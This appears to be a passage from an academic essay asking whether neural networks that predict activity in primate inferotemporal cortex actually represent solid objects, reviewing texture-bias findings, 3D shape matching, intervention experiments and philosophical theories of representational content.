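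Viewpoint is another test, because turning an object in depth hides some features and stretches or compresses others. *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Ratan Murty and Arun, 2015) found that IT neurons respond first according to the view and only later according to the object's identity. The change was greatest for objects that looked much shorter from some angles and that resembled one another. The neurons also became view-invariant for silhouettes, which contain no shading or internal detail, so similarities between the outlines of different views could be enough to produce the later response, without any representation of solid shape.

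The timing also affects the scores. If the neurons shift from encoding view to encoding identity while experimenters are counting spikes, the count mixes the two, and a network could predict much of it from features tied to one view.

IT also carries information about partly hidden objects, but its responses depend on what is in front of them as well. In *Object encoding in macaque inferior temporal cortex under partial occlusion*, Namima and Pasupathy (2018) trained monkeys to judge whether two shapes shown one after the other were the same when randomly placed dots hid parts of the second. The IT responses depended mainly on the shape behind the dots and on the total area the dots covered.

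### Responses to texture in object-selective cortex

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) found that responses in human object-selective cortex are not very sensitive to how the parts of an object fit together. Both these responses and the features of neural networks barely distinguished natural objects from scrambled images with the same complex features, although people told the images apart easily.

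Earlier work had found something similar in network behaviour. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that the classifier VGG-19 still named objects well after the researchers scrambled their parts, when people mostly could not recognise them. When the researchers kept the overall shape and altered the local contours instead, people did extremely well, but the network's five best guesses never included the right answer. In these tests, people relied on overall shape and the network on local features. Jagadeesh and Gardner add that the responses of visual cortex, at least as a brain scanner measures them, look more like the network's behaviour than like people's.

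*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes macaque IT responses to new objects whose shape, texture and pose the researchers varied independently. The neurons were tuned to both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. The researchers then tested whether the IT responses grouped a sample object with one of the same shape or one of the same texture. The responses consistently grouped objects by texture, and this bias was about as strong as in the networks.

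Texture can account for the large-scale layout of human visual cortex, where regions differ in whether they respond more to animals or to objects, and more to big things or to small ones. *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream* reports that "texforms", unrecognisable images that keep some of an object's texture and rough form, are enough to produce this layout along the whole ventral stream.

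Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from V1, V4 and the posterior part of IT in macaques while searching for images that raised a site's firing rate. They compared two image generators: DeePSim, which makes texture-like patterns without whole objects, and BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. After each round, a search algorithm varied the images that had produced the most spikes to make the next set. The table gives the number of sessions in which firing reliably increased.

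| Area | Texture-like images | Object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the best images from BigGAN and DeePSim drove the neurons about equally strongly. For one site, BigGAN produced a bird standing on grass and DeePSim produced a brown curved surface. Both images contained a curved edge like the bird's neck. The effective images were not templates of whole objects, and any object with such an edge in the right place might have worked as well. The same neurons tended to respond more to DeePSim's textures at first and more to BigGAN's object-like images later, which is another sign that a single spike count misses part of the response.

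Wang and Ponce ran the same competition on the units of artificial networks. The texture-like images won in every layer they tested, including the final classification layer, whereas posterior IT showed no such preference at the end of the search. Ordinary predictivity scores would not reveal this difference, because they compare responses to a fixed set of images and don't measure what a unit would respond to most.

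### What a texture-like response means for a benchmark

If responses to an object and to its scrambled version are nearly the same, a network can predict them well without capturing how the parts fit together. Suppose that 90% of the explainable variance at a site depends on texture and 10% on the arrangement of parts, and that the two vary independently. A network that captured the texture perfectly and the arrangement not at all would have a noise-corrected correlation of

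$$\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95$$

Capturing the arrangement as well would raise this only to 1. Real networks explain roughly half of the variance in IT, so errors of other kinds could easily hide a difference of 0.05. Texture and shape also tend to occur together in ordinary photographs, so a texture model would account for some of the remaining 10% without capturing the arrangement.

Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, tested how much of networks' fit to the human brain comes from texture. They recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed 200 photographs, a texture version of each, and a version with the object cut out from its background. For every pair of images, they measured how much the brain responses differed and how much a network's activity differed, then used the network's differences to predict the brain's for new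 images and new people.

All five networks predicted responses to the textures better than responses to the original photographs. Network features computed from the textures also predicted people's responses to the originals almost as well as features computed from the originals did. The textures no longer contained a recognisable object, so most of what the networks predicted did not depend on one.

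There are two reasons to interpret this finding cautiously. Scalp electrodes pick up activity from a large part of visual cortex, not just the areas that respond to objects. The researchers also made the textures by copying the feature statistics of VGG-19, which is closely related to one of the networks they tested, so the textures preserve the kind of information that such networks use.

The texture results and those of Hong and colleagues can both be true, though they may seem to conflict. Suppose a change of texture alters the responses of 100 sites by one unit each, and a change of pose alters four of them by one unit each. The distance between the patterns of activity before and after the change is √100, or 10, for texture and √4, or 2, for pose. Any comparison based on overall distance will group images by texture, but a readout that gives most of its weight to the four sites can still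 recover the pose. An encoding score is closer to the distance comparison, because a network scores higher by predicting whatever varies most at each site.

### Perceptual effects that networks share and lack

A more direct approach is to test whether networks respond to distal properties the way primates do. In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) restated well-known effects from psychology and neuroscience as comparisons of distances. If two images look alike to a person, their patterns of activity in a network should lie close together.

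For three-dimensional shape, they used line drawings of cuboids. Two cuboids in different orientations may differ only in a Y-shaped junction of lines. People quickly find the odd one out among such cuboids, but they are slow when a flat pattern contains the same Y-shaped difference. The index for this effect is

$$I_{3D}=\frac{d_{\text{cuboids}}-d_{\text{flat}}}{d_{\text{cuboids}}+d_{\text{flat}}}$$

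where each d is the distance between the network's responses to a pair of images. If the cuboids were three times as far apart as the flat patterns, the index would be 0.5. A network that compared only the lines would score about zero. VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, scored near or below zero in every layer.

Occlusion gave a similar result. To people, a square next to a disk looks much like the same square partly covering the disk, because they see two complete shapes either way. A control image with an equally large change in its lines looks quite different. VGG-16 represented the covered and uncovered displays as further apart than the controls in every layer, although training brought it a little closer to the human pattern.

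The table lists most of the effects that Jacob and colleagues tested. They judged each network by its last layer and reached the same answer for VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets.

| Effect in people or monkeys | In the five trained networks |
|---|---|
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than upside-down ones | Yes |
| Objects are harder to recognise in an unlikely setting | Yes |
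| Differences between lines depend on relative, not absolute, length | Yes |
| The response to several objects is close to the average of the separate responses | Yes |
| Differences in solid shape stand out more than equal differences between flat patterns | No |
| A partly covered shape looks much like the complete one | No |
| Swapping which of two shapes is in front changes little | No |
| Some IT neurons separate a pattern from the curvature or tilt of the surface it is on | No |
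| An object broken at a natural joint looks more like the original than one broken elsewhere | No |
| Overall shape stands out more than local detail | No |

Most of the shared effects concern the layout or statistics of the image, while four of the missing ones concern solids, surfaces or what lies in front of what. The last missing effect is odd because VGG-16 showed it before training but not after. Jacob and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet may be the cause, since telling 90 kinds of dog apart favours the use of local detail.

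One could object that a network trained on photographs has no reason to respond sensibly to line drawings of cuboids. Jacob and colleagues reply that people do so without practice. The objection still has some force, because people have spent their lives among solid objects and the networks have seen only labelled pictures. A network might also carry information about depth in a few units that hardly affect the overall distance. Still, neuroscientists used these kinds of network as models of IT for years, so a network can fit IT respectably and lack all these effects. The score may not even penalise a network for lacking them, because only a fraction of IT neurons separate patterns from surfaces, and a median over sites can be unaffected by a minority of them.

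### Training on position and pose

Jacob and colleagues tested only feedforward networks trained to classify objects. They expected that some of the missing effects might appear if a network had to judge three-dimensional shape. One might also expect a network trained on where things are, rather than what they are, to fit the ventral stream differently.

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to report spatial variables, categories, or combinations of the two. They generated the images with a 3D graphics engine, so they knew the exact position and pose of every object. Networks that had learned only a few spatial variables matched recordings from the ventral stream about as closely as networks that had learned hundreds of categories. Networks that estimated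 the spatial variables more accurately also tended to fit the neurons better.

The similar scores weaken the old argument that IT must exist for naming objects because networks trained to name objects predict it best. They also mean that neural fit alone can't tell us whether a network learned about positions or about names. The two kinds of network had very similar internal activity, especially in their early and middle layers, so learning to name a rendered car may require much of the same processing as learning to report which way it faces. If so, a classifier with a good IT score might well carry spatial information it wasn't trained to carry.

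### Matching shapes across viewpoints

Recognising a solid shape from a new angle is a stricter test than reporting an object's pose in a familiar set of renderings. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) tested whether large image networks give similar features to the same physical point in two photographs taken from different positions. All of them got worse as the camera moved further, some very sharply. DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, did best, but even its accuracy was very low for widely separated views.

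The same year, Bonnen and colleagues published a benchmark that gives networks and people the same task. Each trial shows two views of one object and one view of a different object, and the task is to pick out the different one. Some objects are chairs, cars and lamps, while others are abstract shapes without names, so knowing categories doesn't always help. People did far better than any of the image networks.

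Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report the first network to match people on it. The network is VGGT, a transformer that receives several photographs of one scene and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible point is. Nothing in its architecture or training tells it about objects. It also learns how confident to be at each pixel. Leaving out a term that compares neighbouring pixels, the depth loss for a pixel with confidence c and error e has the form

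$$L=c\,e-\alpha\log c$$

High confidence makes errors expensive, while the second term makes low confidence expensive. For a given typical error ē, the loss is lowest when

$$\bar e-\frac{\alpha}{c}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{\alpha}{\bar e}$$

Confidence therefore comes to reflect how accurately the network is likely to place each point. It should be higher for two views of the same object than for views of two different objects, whose points don't correspond.

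Bonnen and colleagues used this to test the network without further training. They gave it each pair of images in a trial, averaged its confidence, and chose the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the odd one out. For example, if two views of one chair had a confidence of 9 together, and each had 4 or 5 when paired with a second chair, the second chair would be the odd one out.

The scores below run from 0% for guessing to 100% for a perfect result. Guessing among three images is right a third of the time, so a score of 78.9% corresponds to about 86% correct answers.

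| Who or what | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% |
| People | 78.9% |
| DINOv2-Large | 28.5% |

The difference between VGGT and people is not statistically significant over the 21 conditions. The human figures come from more than 300 participants and about 25,000 trials. VGGT uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage, so the comparison between the two networks implies that most of what VGGT needs for the task arises in its later layers, which learned to relate one view to another. However, the two networks gave their answers in different ways. For DINOv2, the researchers compared whole images by the similarity of their features, and a readout fitted to the task might have recovered more information from it.

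The trials that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. When Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the network's margin of confidence, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the least confident group to 92.5% in the most confident. They also recorded the earliest of the network's 24 layers at which the correct answer appeared and stayed. People took about 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved earliest and 4.2 seconds on those it solved latest. The correlation between this layer and human reaction time was 0.80 across group averages, but averaging removes most of the variation between trials. With the network's confidence held constant, the correlation was only 0.16. Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the same trials may be hard for VGGT and people even if they solve them differently, especially since people look back and forth between the images and VGGT processes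 them in a single pass.

Training on several views is not enough by itself, since none of the three other multi-view networks that Bonnen and colleagues tested reached human accuracy. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (2026) found that leading networks for 3D reconstruction can invent geometry to fit photographs that do not belong together. A network that did this readily would be bad at telling whether two pictures show the same thing. The shape-matching test is easier, because VGGT only has to be less confident about the wrong pair than about the right one, and does not have to recognise that the wrong pair is impossible.

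Bonnen and colleagues did not compare VGGT's activity with neural recordings, so its success doesn't tell us how well it would predict IT. They do see a loose resemblance to the brain in its design, in which a first stage processes each image and a later stage combines several views. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* likewise suggests that the shape selectivity of perception may depend on processing beyond IT. If so, a network could match IT closely without the stage that relates different views to one solid object, and adding that stage might not improve its IT score.

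## From a neural match to distal content

One argument that a network represents objects is that IT is involved in object perception and one of the network's layers predicts IT activity well. The first premise is partly right, because some IT neurons respond to solid shape and physical size, although much of IT's activity follows texture. The later steps of the argument also have problems.

### Why a match to V1 is not enough

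Much of the work on robustness has measured fit to V1 instead of IT. V1 cells, like the Gabor filters that imitate them, respond mainly to local edges and contrast. The rim of a plate, the border of its shadow and a line printed on the tablecloth can produce the same contrast in the small patch of the image that one filter covers. The filter gives the same output for all three, although only the rim is the edge of an object. To tell them apart, a visual system has to combine information from a wider area, and V1 cells do this only to a limited extent.

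V1 carries information about objects, but so do the retina and the pixels of a photograph. A match to a camera sensor wouldn't show that a network represents objects such as plates. A network with a good V1 score may or may not have later layers that represent objects.

### Carrying information and using it

A match to IT is more relevant, but an encoding model only shows that a weighted sum of a layer's activity can predict a neuron's response. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that weighted sums matter because the neurons that receive signals from an area can do little more than add them up with different weights. Anything those neurons respond to must therefore be available as roughly a weighted sum of the area's activity. The next stage could use information in this form, but this doesn't show that it does.

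Suppose a layer has one unit that follows an object's shape, s, and another that follows its texture, t. A neuron in IT responds only to shape, and the network classifies images only by texture:

$$\hat y_{\text{neuron}}=1\cdot s+0\cdot t,\qquad \text{answer}=0\cdot s+1\cdot t$$

The encoding model predicts the neuron perfectly, but switching off the shape unit would not change how the network classifies any image.

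Prince, Alvarez and Konkle base their proposal on this distinction in *Representation with a capital 'R'*. They use "representation" for information that a system encodes, and "Representation" for information that it also uses. For example, experimenters can identify houses and chairs from the activity of face-selective neurons, but if the brain does not use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, it does not Represent them there. To test for Representation, researchers have to change the activity and see what else changes.

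They tried this on AlexNet. They fitted two encoding models from the same layer to the average response of one person's fusiform face area, a region of human visual cortex that responds most to faces. One used ridge regression. The other allowed only positive weights and used lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero. The models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. For each model, they then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much accuracy the network lost on each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

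The correlation between the two sets of losses was only 0.149, so one explains about 2% of the variation in the other. If both models had identified the units that matter for recognising faces, the losses should have been similar. Switching off the units from the lasso model impaired recognition of some categories whose photographs often include faces, such as trombones and balance beams. For the ridge model, the worst-affected categories included container ships and poles.

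Part of the difference probably comes from the regression methods. Ridge regression spreads weight over many units with similar responses, while lasso tends to keep only a few of them, so the top 1% of units may account for much less of the ridge model's predictions. The comparison also covers only one layer and one brain region in one person. It still illustrates why a large regression weight is poor evidence that a unit has the same function as the brain region it predicts.

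Maps of the pixels that most affect a network's answer also give evidence of which information it uses. Linsley and colleagues compared such maps with the parts of photographs that people had marked as important in the ClickMe game. An adversarially trained ResNet50 matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well, and their answers often depended on backgrounds, watermarks and other features that matter less to people. Such a network might carry plenty of information about an object's shape and still identify the object from its surroundings.

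### Stimulating IT

Researchers can also intervene in the brain by passing a small current through an electrode. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of a patient who had electrodes on the visual cortex as part of treatment for epilepsy. When doctors stimulated a face-selective region, the patient saw illusory faces on whatever object was in view. Such reports are good evidence that activity in high-level visual cortex affects what people see.

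Mehrer and colleagues asked whether a network could predict the effects of stimulation. An ordinary network is unsuitable because current spreads to neighbouring neurons, and the units in an ordinary layer have no neighbours in that sense. They therefore used networks whose units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, with training that encourages nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons in IT tend to do. They compared the network's responses with those of two macaques to the same images, and found the position on the sheet where a simulated electrode array best matched the real one, which gave each real electrode a counterpart in the network.

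They simulated the effect of current on a unit at distance d from the electrode as

$$\Delta r(d)=\min\big(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f,\ r_{\max}\big)\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

Here r_base is the baseline firing rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of current pulses per second, γ converts pulses into extra firing, and r_max caps the result at 200 spikes per second. The distance λ grows with the current I. If λ were half a millimetre, a unit half a millimetre from the electrode would receive 37% of the effect at the electrode itself.

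For each electrode, the researchers generated series of seven images that gradually changed whatever the neurons at that site responded to. A monkey saw one image from a series and chose which of the two end images it resembled more. The researchers used the network to predict which combinations of electrode and series would produce the largest shifts in choice under stimulation, then tested those combinations in the animals.

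| Experiment | Did stimulation reliably shift choices? | Correlation between predicted and measured shifts |
|---|---|---|
| First, two monkeys | No | 0.58 and 0.53 |
| Second, one monkey | Yes (p = 0.043) | 0.09 |

In the first experiment, the network predicted which combinations would have larger effects, but the shifts were not reliably above zero. In the second, stimulation shifted choices, but the network could not predict where the shifts would be largest. The signal from the second monkey's electrodes had become too weak for that animal to take part again. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge these mixed results. They also acknowledge that they had no time to test randomly chosen electrodes and images, so the network's guidance may have contributed little to the shift in the second experiment.

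With stronger results, this method would provide much better evidence for a shared representation than an encoding score does, because it tests the effects of the activity in both the network and the animal. It would still not show whether the shared content is distal. The image series varied whatever the site responded to, so a monkey's choice could shift because an image seemed to show a different object or just because it seemed to have a different texture.

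### Robustness without constancy, and constancy without robustness

Resistance to adversarial perturbations is another property that people sometimes treat as a sign of humanlike representation. But robustness is a condition on pixels alone, while constancy concerns a property d of the thing in the scene, such as the true shape of a plate. If x is an image of the scene, a readout h of the network's activity has constancy for d if

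$$h(x)\approx d(x)$$

for images taken under widely different viewing conditions. The readout has to stay the same when only the viewing conditions change, and it has to change when the property does.

A simple program can be robust but have no constancy. Suppose a program reports whether the average brightness of an image is above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can change the average by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The attacker therefore cannot change the program's answer for any image with an average below 0.46 or above 0.54. But the answer is about the light reaching the camera, so it may change when someone dims a lamp.

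Robust networks can also miss changes in what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) altered images of handwritten digits so that people read a different digit, while keeping the changes within the size limit that certain networks could withstand. The networks still gave the original label, and for some of them a mathematical guarantee of robustness ensured this. Training a network to ignore every change below a certain size works well only if no change that small alters what the image shows.

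Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a similar failure in a network that had learned to recognise objects made of parts. When the experimenters kept the parts but swapped which was above and which was below, people changed their classification and the network did not. Its classification stayed the same when the object itself changed, which is the reverse of what constancy requires.

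The light-adaptation stage of an EVNet is an example of the opposite combination. Its output stays the same when the light on a scene doubles, even though this changes the pixels a great deal. If the values in a 224-pixel-wide image average 0.25, doubling them is a change with an L2 size of at least 97, whereas people barely notice a perturbation of size 1. But the stage does not remove an adversarial perturbation, which stays as large relative to the rest of the image as it was before. The constancy is also of a very simple kind. True lightness constancy is harder, since moving a lamp brightens some surfaces more than others.

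A lack of robustness suggests that a network relies partly on features that people don't use. Making the network robust removes this reason to doubt that its answers depend on objects. But to show that they do, researchers need images of the same object under different viewing conditions, as in the tests of matching shapes across viewpoints.

### What gives an internal state its content

Whether a match to IT is evidence about content also depends on what makes an internal state represent a plate rather than an ellipse on the retina. Philosophers disagree about this, and a neural match has a different significance on each of the main accounts.

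According to Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the important question is whether the system has perceptual constancies. The content of a perceptual state also depends on what the perceptual system interacted with in its environment as it developed and evolved. On this account, a match to IT is indirect evidence at best. If the test images showed the same objects from many angles and under many lights, a close match would make it more likely that the layer shared any constancies present in IT. Testing the layer for constancy would be more direct and would not require monkey data. A network that recognises solid shapes across viewpoints but fits IT badly would have a better claim to represent them than one that fits IT very well but treats each view as a new object.

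Burge also describes perception as something an individual does, a condition that is hard to apply to a network that only sorts files. Constancy in one of the network's layers might satisfy the part of his account about processing without making the network a perceiver.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a larger role to function in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On his account, a state has content when a system uses a relation between that state and the world to perform a task. The relation may be a correlation, such as a cell firing more when fruit is ripe, or a correspondence between two structures, such as a map and a town. The system must perform the task reliably in varied circumstances, and something must explain why it does so, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the task's contribution to an animal's survival.

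Networks can plausibly meet these conditions. Training changes the weights in response to wrong answers, which is a form of learning from feedback. But a classifier's task is to label photographs correctly, while a monkey uses vision to find food, grasp branches and avoid predators. On Shea's account, what a layer represents depends on which relation between its activity and the world explains how the network gets the labels right. If that relation is to fur texture, the layer's activity represents something about fur, even if the same activity predicts the responses of an IT neuron that helps the monkey grasp a solid object. The neural match is useful mainly as a source of hypotheses about which stages of the network to compare with IT. Intervention experiments then have to show what those stages do.

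A neural match bears most directly on content under theories that ground content in structural similarity. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that the relations between internal states should parallel the relations between the things they represent, even though the internal representation of a square need not itself be square. If a cup is more like a bowl than like a ladder, the state for the cup should be closer to the state for the bowl. Representational similarity analysis, a common alternative to encoding models, compares these relations across systems. Researchers measure how different a brain's responses are to the two images in every pair, do the same for a network, and correlate the two lists of differences.

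Even then, the match is between the network and the brain, while the content depends on a match between the network and the world. Correlations do not carry over reliably from one pair to the next. If the network's list has a correlation of a with IT's list, and IT's list has a correlation of b with the true differences in the objects' shapes, all that follows about the correlation r between the network's list and the true differences is that

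$$r\ \ge\ ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Suppose that the network accounts for half of the variation in IT's list, and that IT's list accounts for half of the variation in the true differences. Then a and b are both 0.71, and the lower limit is zero, so the network's structure could match IT's this well and still be uncorrelated with the differences between the objects' shapes. If both correlations were 0.95, the limit would be 0.81. A structural argument therefore needs a very close match at both steps, and networks do not yet match IT that closely.

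*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a network's representational structure matched IT's even though the network relied on pixels added to the images. Dujmović and colleagues added a small patch to photographs of objects, in a position that depended on the object's category, and trained a network to classify the altered photographs, which it learned to do by relying on the patches. They had chosen the positions to mirror the similarities between IT's responses to the categories. If IT responded similarly to cars and planes but very differently to faces, for example, the patches for cars and planes would be close together and the patch for faces further away. With the right arrangement, the network's structure matched IT's as well as the structure of networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered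 photographs did.

The position of a patch of pixels is a purely proximal property, so a match in structure cannot be enough for distal content. The experimenters had to know IT's structure to build this coincidence, and ordinary photographs contain only weaker ones, such as the coincidence between shape and texture. Defenders of structural accounts usually add that a system must use the structure, or that the structure must have the right causal connection to what it represents. These additions bring structural accounts closer to Shea's and make the score less decisive.

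### A perfect copy of IT

Better recordings and better networks would reduce the gap between a network and IT, which raises the question of what would follow if the gap closed completely. An experimenter's table of average spike counts is already a perfect copy in one sense, because it reproduces the recorded responses exactly, but nobody thinks the table sees anything. A more interesting copy would be a program that gave the response of every IT neuron to any image.

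On a purely structural account, this program would have whatever content IT's responses have, because the relations among its states would be the same. A scientist could read any constancy out of the program that they could read out of IT. The program would still lack any content that depends on processing beyond IT.

On an account like Shea's, the program would have little or none of IT's content at first, because nothing uses its output to do what IT helps the monkey to do. If engineers connected the program to a robot arm and trained the arm to pick up cups, parts of the program's activity might come to represent the positions and shapes of cups, depending on how the robot used them. Other parts, matching IT activity that helps a monkey to recognise its companions, might represent nothing in the robot.

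Burge's emphasis on history leads to a related result. Imagine two monkeys whose IT neurons respond identically to every pattern of light. One grew up among solid objects, and the other grew up seeing only pictures of them on a screen. The same activity would have had different causes in the two animals, which is a reason to say that it represents cups in the first and pictures of cups in the second. A network that learned only from photographs is more like the second monkey. The comparison isn't exact, since photographs are images of solid objects, and people who label them name the objects rather than the pictures.

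### The dispute over prediction and explanation

Neural scores remain relevant on all of these accounts. If a score were good evidence that a network works the way the visual system does, it would also be good evidence about what the network uses and represents. Researchers have long disputed whether a score is good evidence that a network works this way.

Cao and Yamins argue that some networks are mechanistic explanations of the ventral stream. They start from a standard proposed by the philosophers Kaplan and Craver in 2011, under which the parts of an explanatory model should correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the model's parts should correspond to causes in the mechanism. They add two requirements. The model must run, taking new inputs of the kind the real system receives and producing the behaviour in question. The mapping from the model to an animal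 must also be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal to another.

The second requirement is Cao and Yamins's defence of linear mappings. Neurons in one monkey's IT have no exact counterparts in another's, so researchers have to predict a neuron in the first animal from a weighted sum of neurons in the second. If two monkeys count as having the same kind of visual system despite this, it seems unfair to demand a neuron-by-neuron match from a network. Cao and Yamins admit that nobody yet has enough data to know whether linear mappings are the right class. They suspect the right class is stricter, because a linear mapping could turn a population with many face cells into one with hardly any.

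These requirements exclude some very good predictors. For instance, a seven-layer network can learn to reproduce how a single cortical neuron responds to its inputs, but its layers don't correspond to anything inside the cell. A convolutional network trained on ImageNet meets the requirements better, because its early, middle and late layers best predict early, middle and late areas of the ventral stream, respectively.

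Cao and Yamins also think the fit is closer than it looks. The networks they discuss explain about half of the variance in IT, a correlation of about 0.7. But unpublished work suggested to them that one monkey's IT predicts another's with a correlation of only about 0.8, and if so, a model can hardly be expected to do better. They give a corrected correlation of 0.93, although dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives only 0.88, or 77% of the variance. They regard the remaining gap as a real failure, and think closing it will probably require feedback connections.

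Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict neural responses well without working the way the brain does. They borrow the example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although the two have nothing in common inside. They also point out that a network's score can differ greatly between tests of the same brain area. Across the networks on Brain-Score, the results of two V1 tests had a correlation of only 0.42, and one version of MobileNet scored 0.783 on the first and 0.245 on the second. They want controlled experiments that change one property of the image at a time, as psychologists have done for decades, instead of scores averaged over many kinds of variation.

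Bowers and colleagues also have a theoretical reason for doubt that directly concerns distal content. They favour the view that human vision uses the retinal image only to work out what is in the world. Because the image is ambiguous, the visual system must rely on built-in assumptions, such as rules about which contours belong together. A network that learns to label photographs may not need these assumptions, and current networks show little sign of having acquired them.

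The clock is a weaker objection to Cao and Yamins than to a simple reading of Brain-Score, because their standard requires the intermediate parts to match as well as the final output. The network that relied on pixel patches also fails their test, since it would stop working on ordinary photographs. The hardest case for them is a network that recognises ordinary photographs by texture. It runs, maps linearly onto IT, and has stages that line up with the visual areas in roughly the right order, so only an experiment that separates texture from shape would reveal the difference.

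In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply that the critics offer no better model. Theories designed to explain a single illusion or grouping effect apply to almost no other images, whereas a network makes a prediction for every image. They propose turning the critics' favourite experiments into Brain-Score tests. They had already done this with a study of how people perceive overall shape, and found that some networks matched the human results as closely as noise in the data allowed. In another commentary, Golan, Taylor and colleagues describe neural networks as a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks doesn't count against all of them.

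Bowers and his co-authors respond to these and other critics in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023). They deny having asked researchers to abandon neural networks, and they object to requiring that a model process photographs before it is considered. JIM, a network from 1992, recognises only simple line drawings, but unlike current networks, it accounts for people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together. They add that even a perfect score would not show how a network makes its predictions.

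Some of this disagreement is about the word "explain". In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues observe that people who expect an explanation to describe causes accurately tend to say that networks don't explain vision, while those who expect it to improve understanding tend to say that they do. They recommend asking how much a given network explains about a given phenomenon. For the perception of solid objects, this advice supports Bowers and colleagues' view of what evidence is needed, because an average over mixed images cannot isolate the phenomenon. It also supports DiCarlo and colleagues' view of how to gather that evidence, because a public benchmark can include controlled experiments and report each result separately.

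*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), by Feather and colleagues, proposes a stricter standard, under which a model would have to match both behaviour and the brain's internal activity as closely as careful measurements allow. This would exclude networks that behave like people but work differently inside, and networks that predict neural activity well but make different mistakes from people. A network that used only texture might still pass if the test images never separated texture from shape. A network might also match both behaviour and neural activity even if the matching activity did not produce its behaviour. Ruling that out would require switching off units or stimulating neurons.

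### Degrees of match and degrees of representation

A network's neural score can rise without the network coming any closer to representing objects. Colaço and colleagues argue that explanation, like neural scores, comes in degrees, and that most models explain some aspects of a system and not others. A single score does not identify those aspects. Suppose that one network explains half of the variance in IT because it captures texture, and another explains half because it captures solid shape. Their scores are equal, but only the second has much claim to represent solid objects. Raising the first network's score from 0.5 to 0.6 with a better model of texture would not bring it closer to representing them.

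A graded claim makes more sense when the measure concerns one distal property. Psychologists have long used such a measure for human constancy, known as the Brunswik ratio:

$$k=\frac{R-P}{D-P}$$

In the formula k = (R − P)/(D − P), D is the distal value, P is the proximal value, and R is the observer's response. A round plate has a height-to-width ratio of 1, but seen from a chair at the table, its outline might have a ratio of 0.5. If a person judges the plate's ratio to be 0.8, then k is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. It would be 0 if the judgement matched the outline and 1 if it matched the plate's actual shape. People often fall in between, so a network need not reach 1 to be humanlike.

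Researchers could calculate the same ratio for a readout from a network layer and a readout from IT at many different slants. If both ratios were near 0.9 for slightly tilted plates and fell together towards 0.2 for steeply tilted ones, this would be good evidence that the readouts carry similar information about shape over a similar range. Researchers would also need to test an oval dish seen face-on, with the same outline as the tilted plate, because a readout that classified everything as round would get a perfect ratio for round plates. To show that the network also uses the information, they would have to change the activity that the readout is based on and check that the network's answers about the plate changed too.
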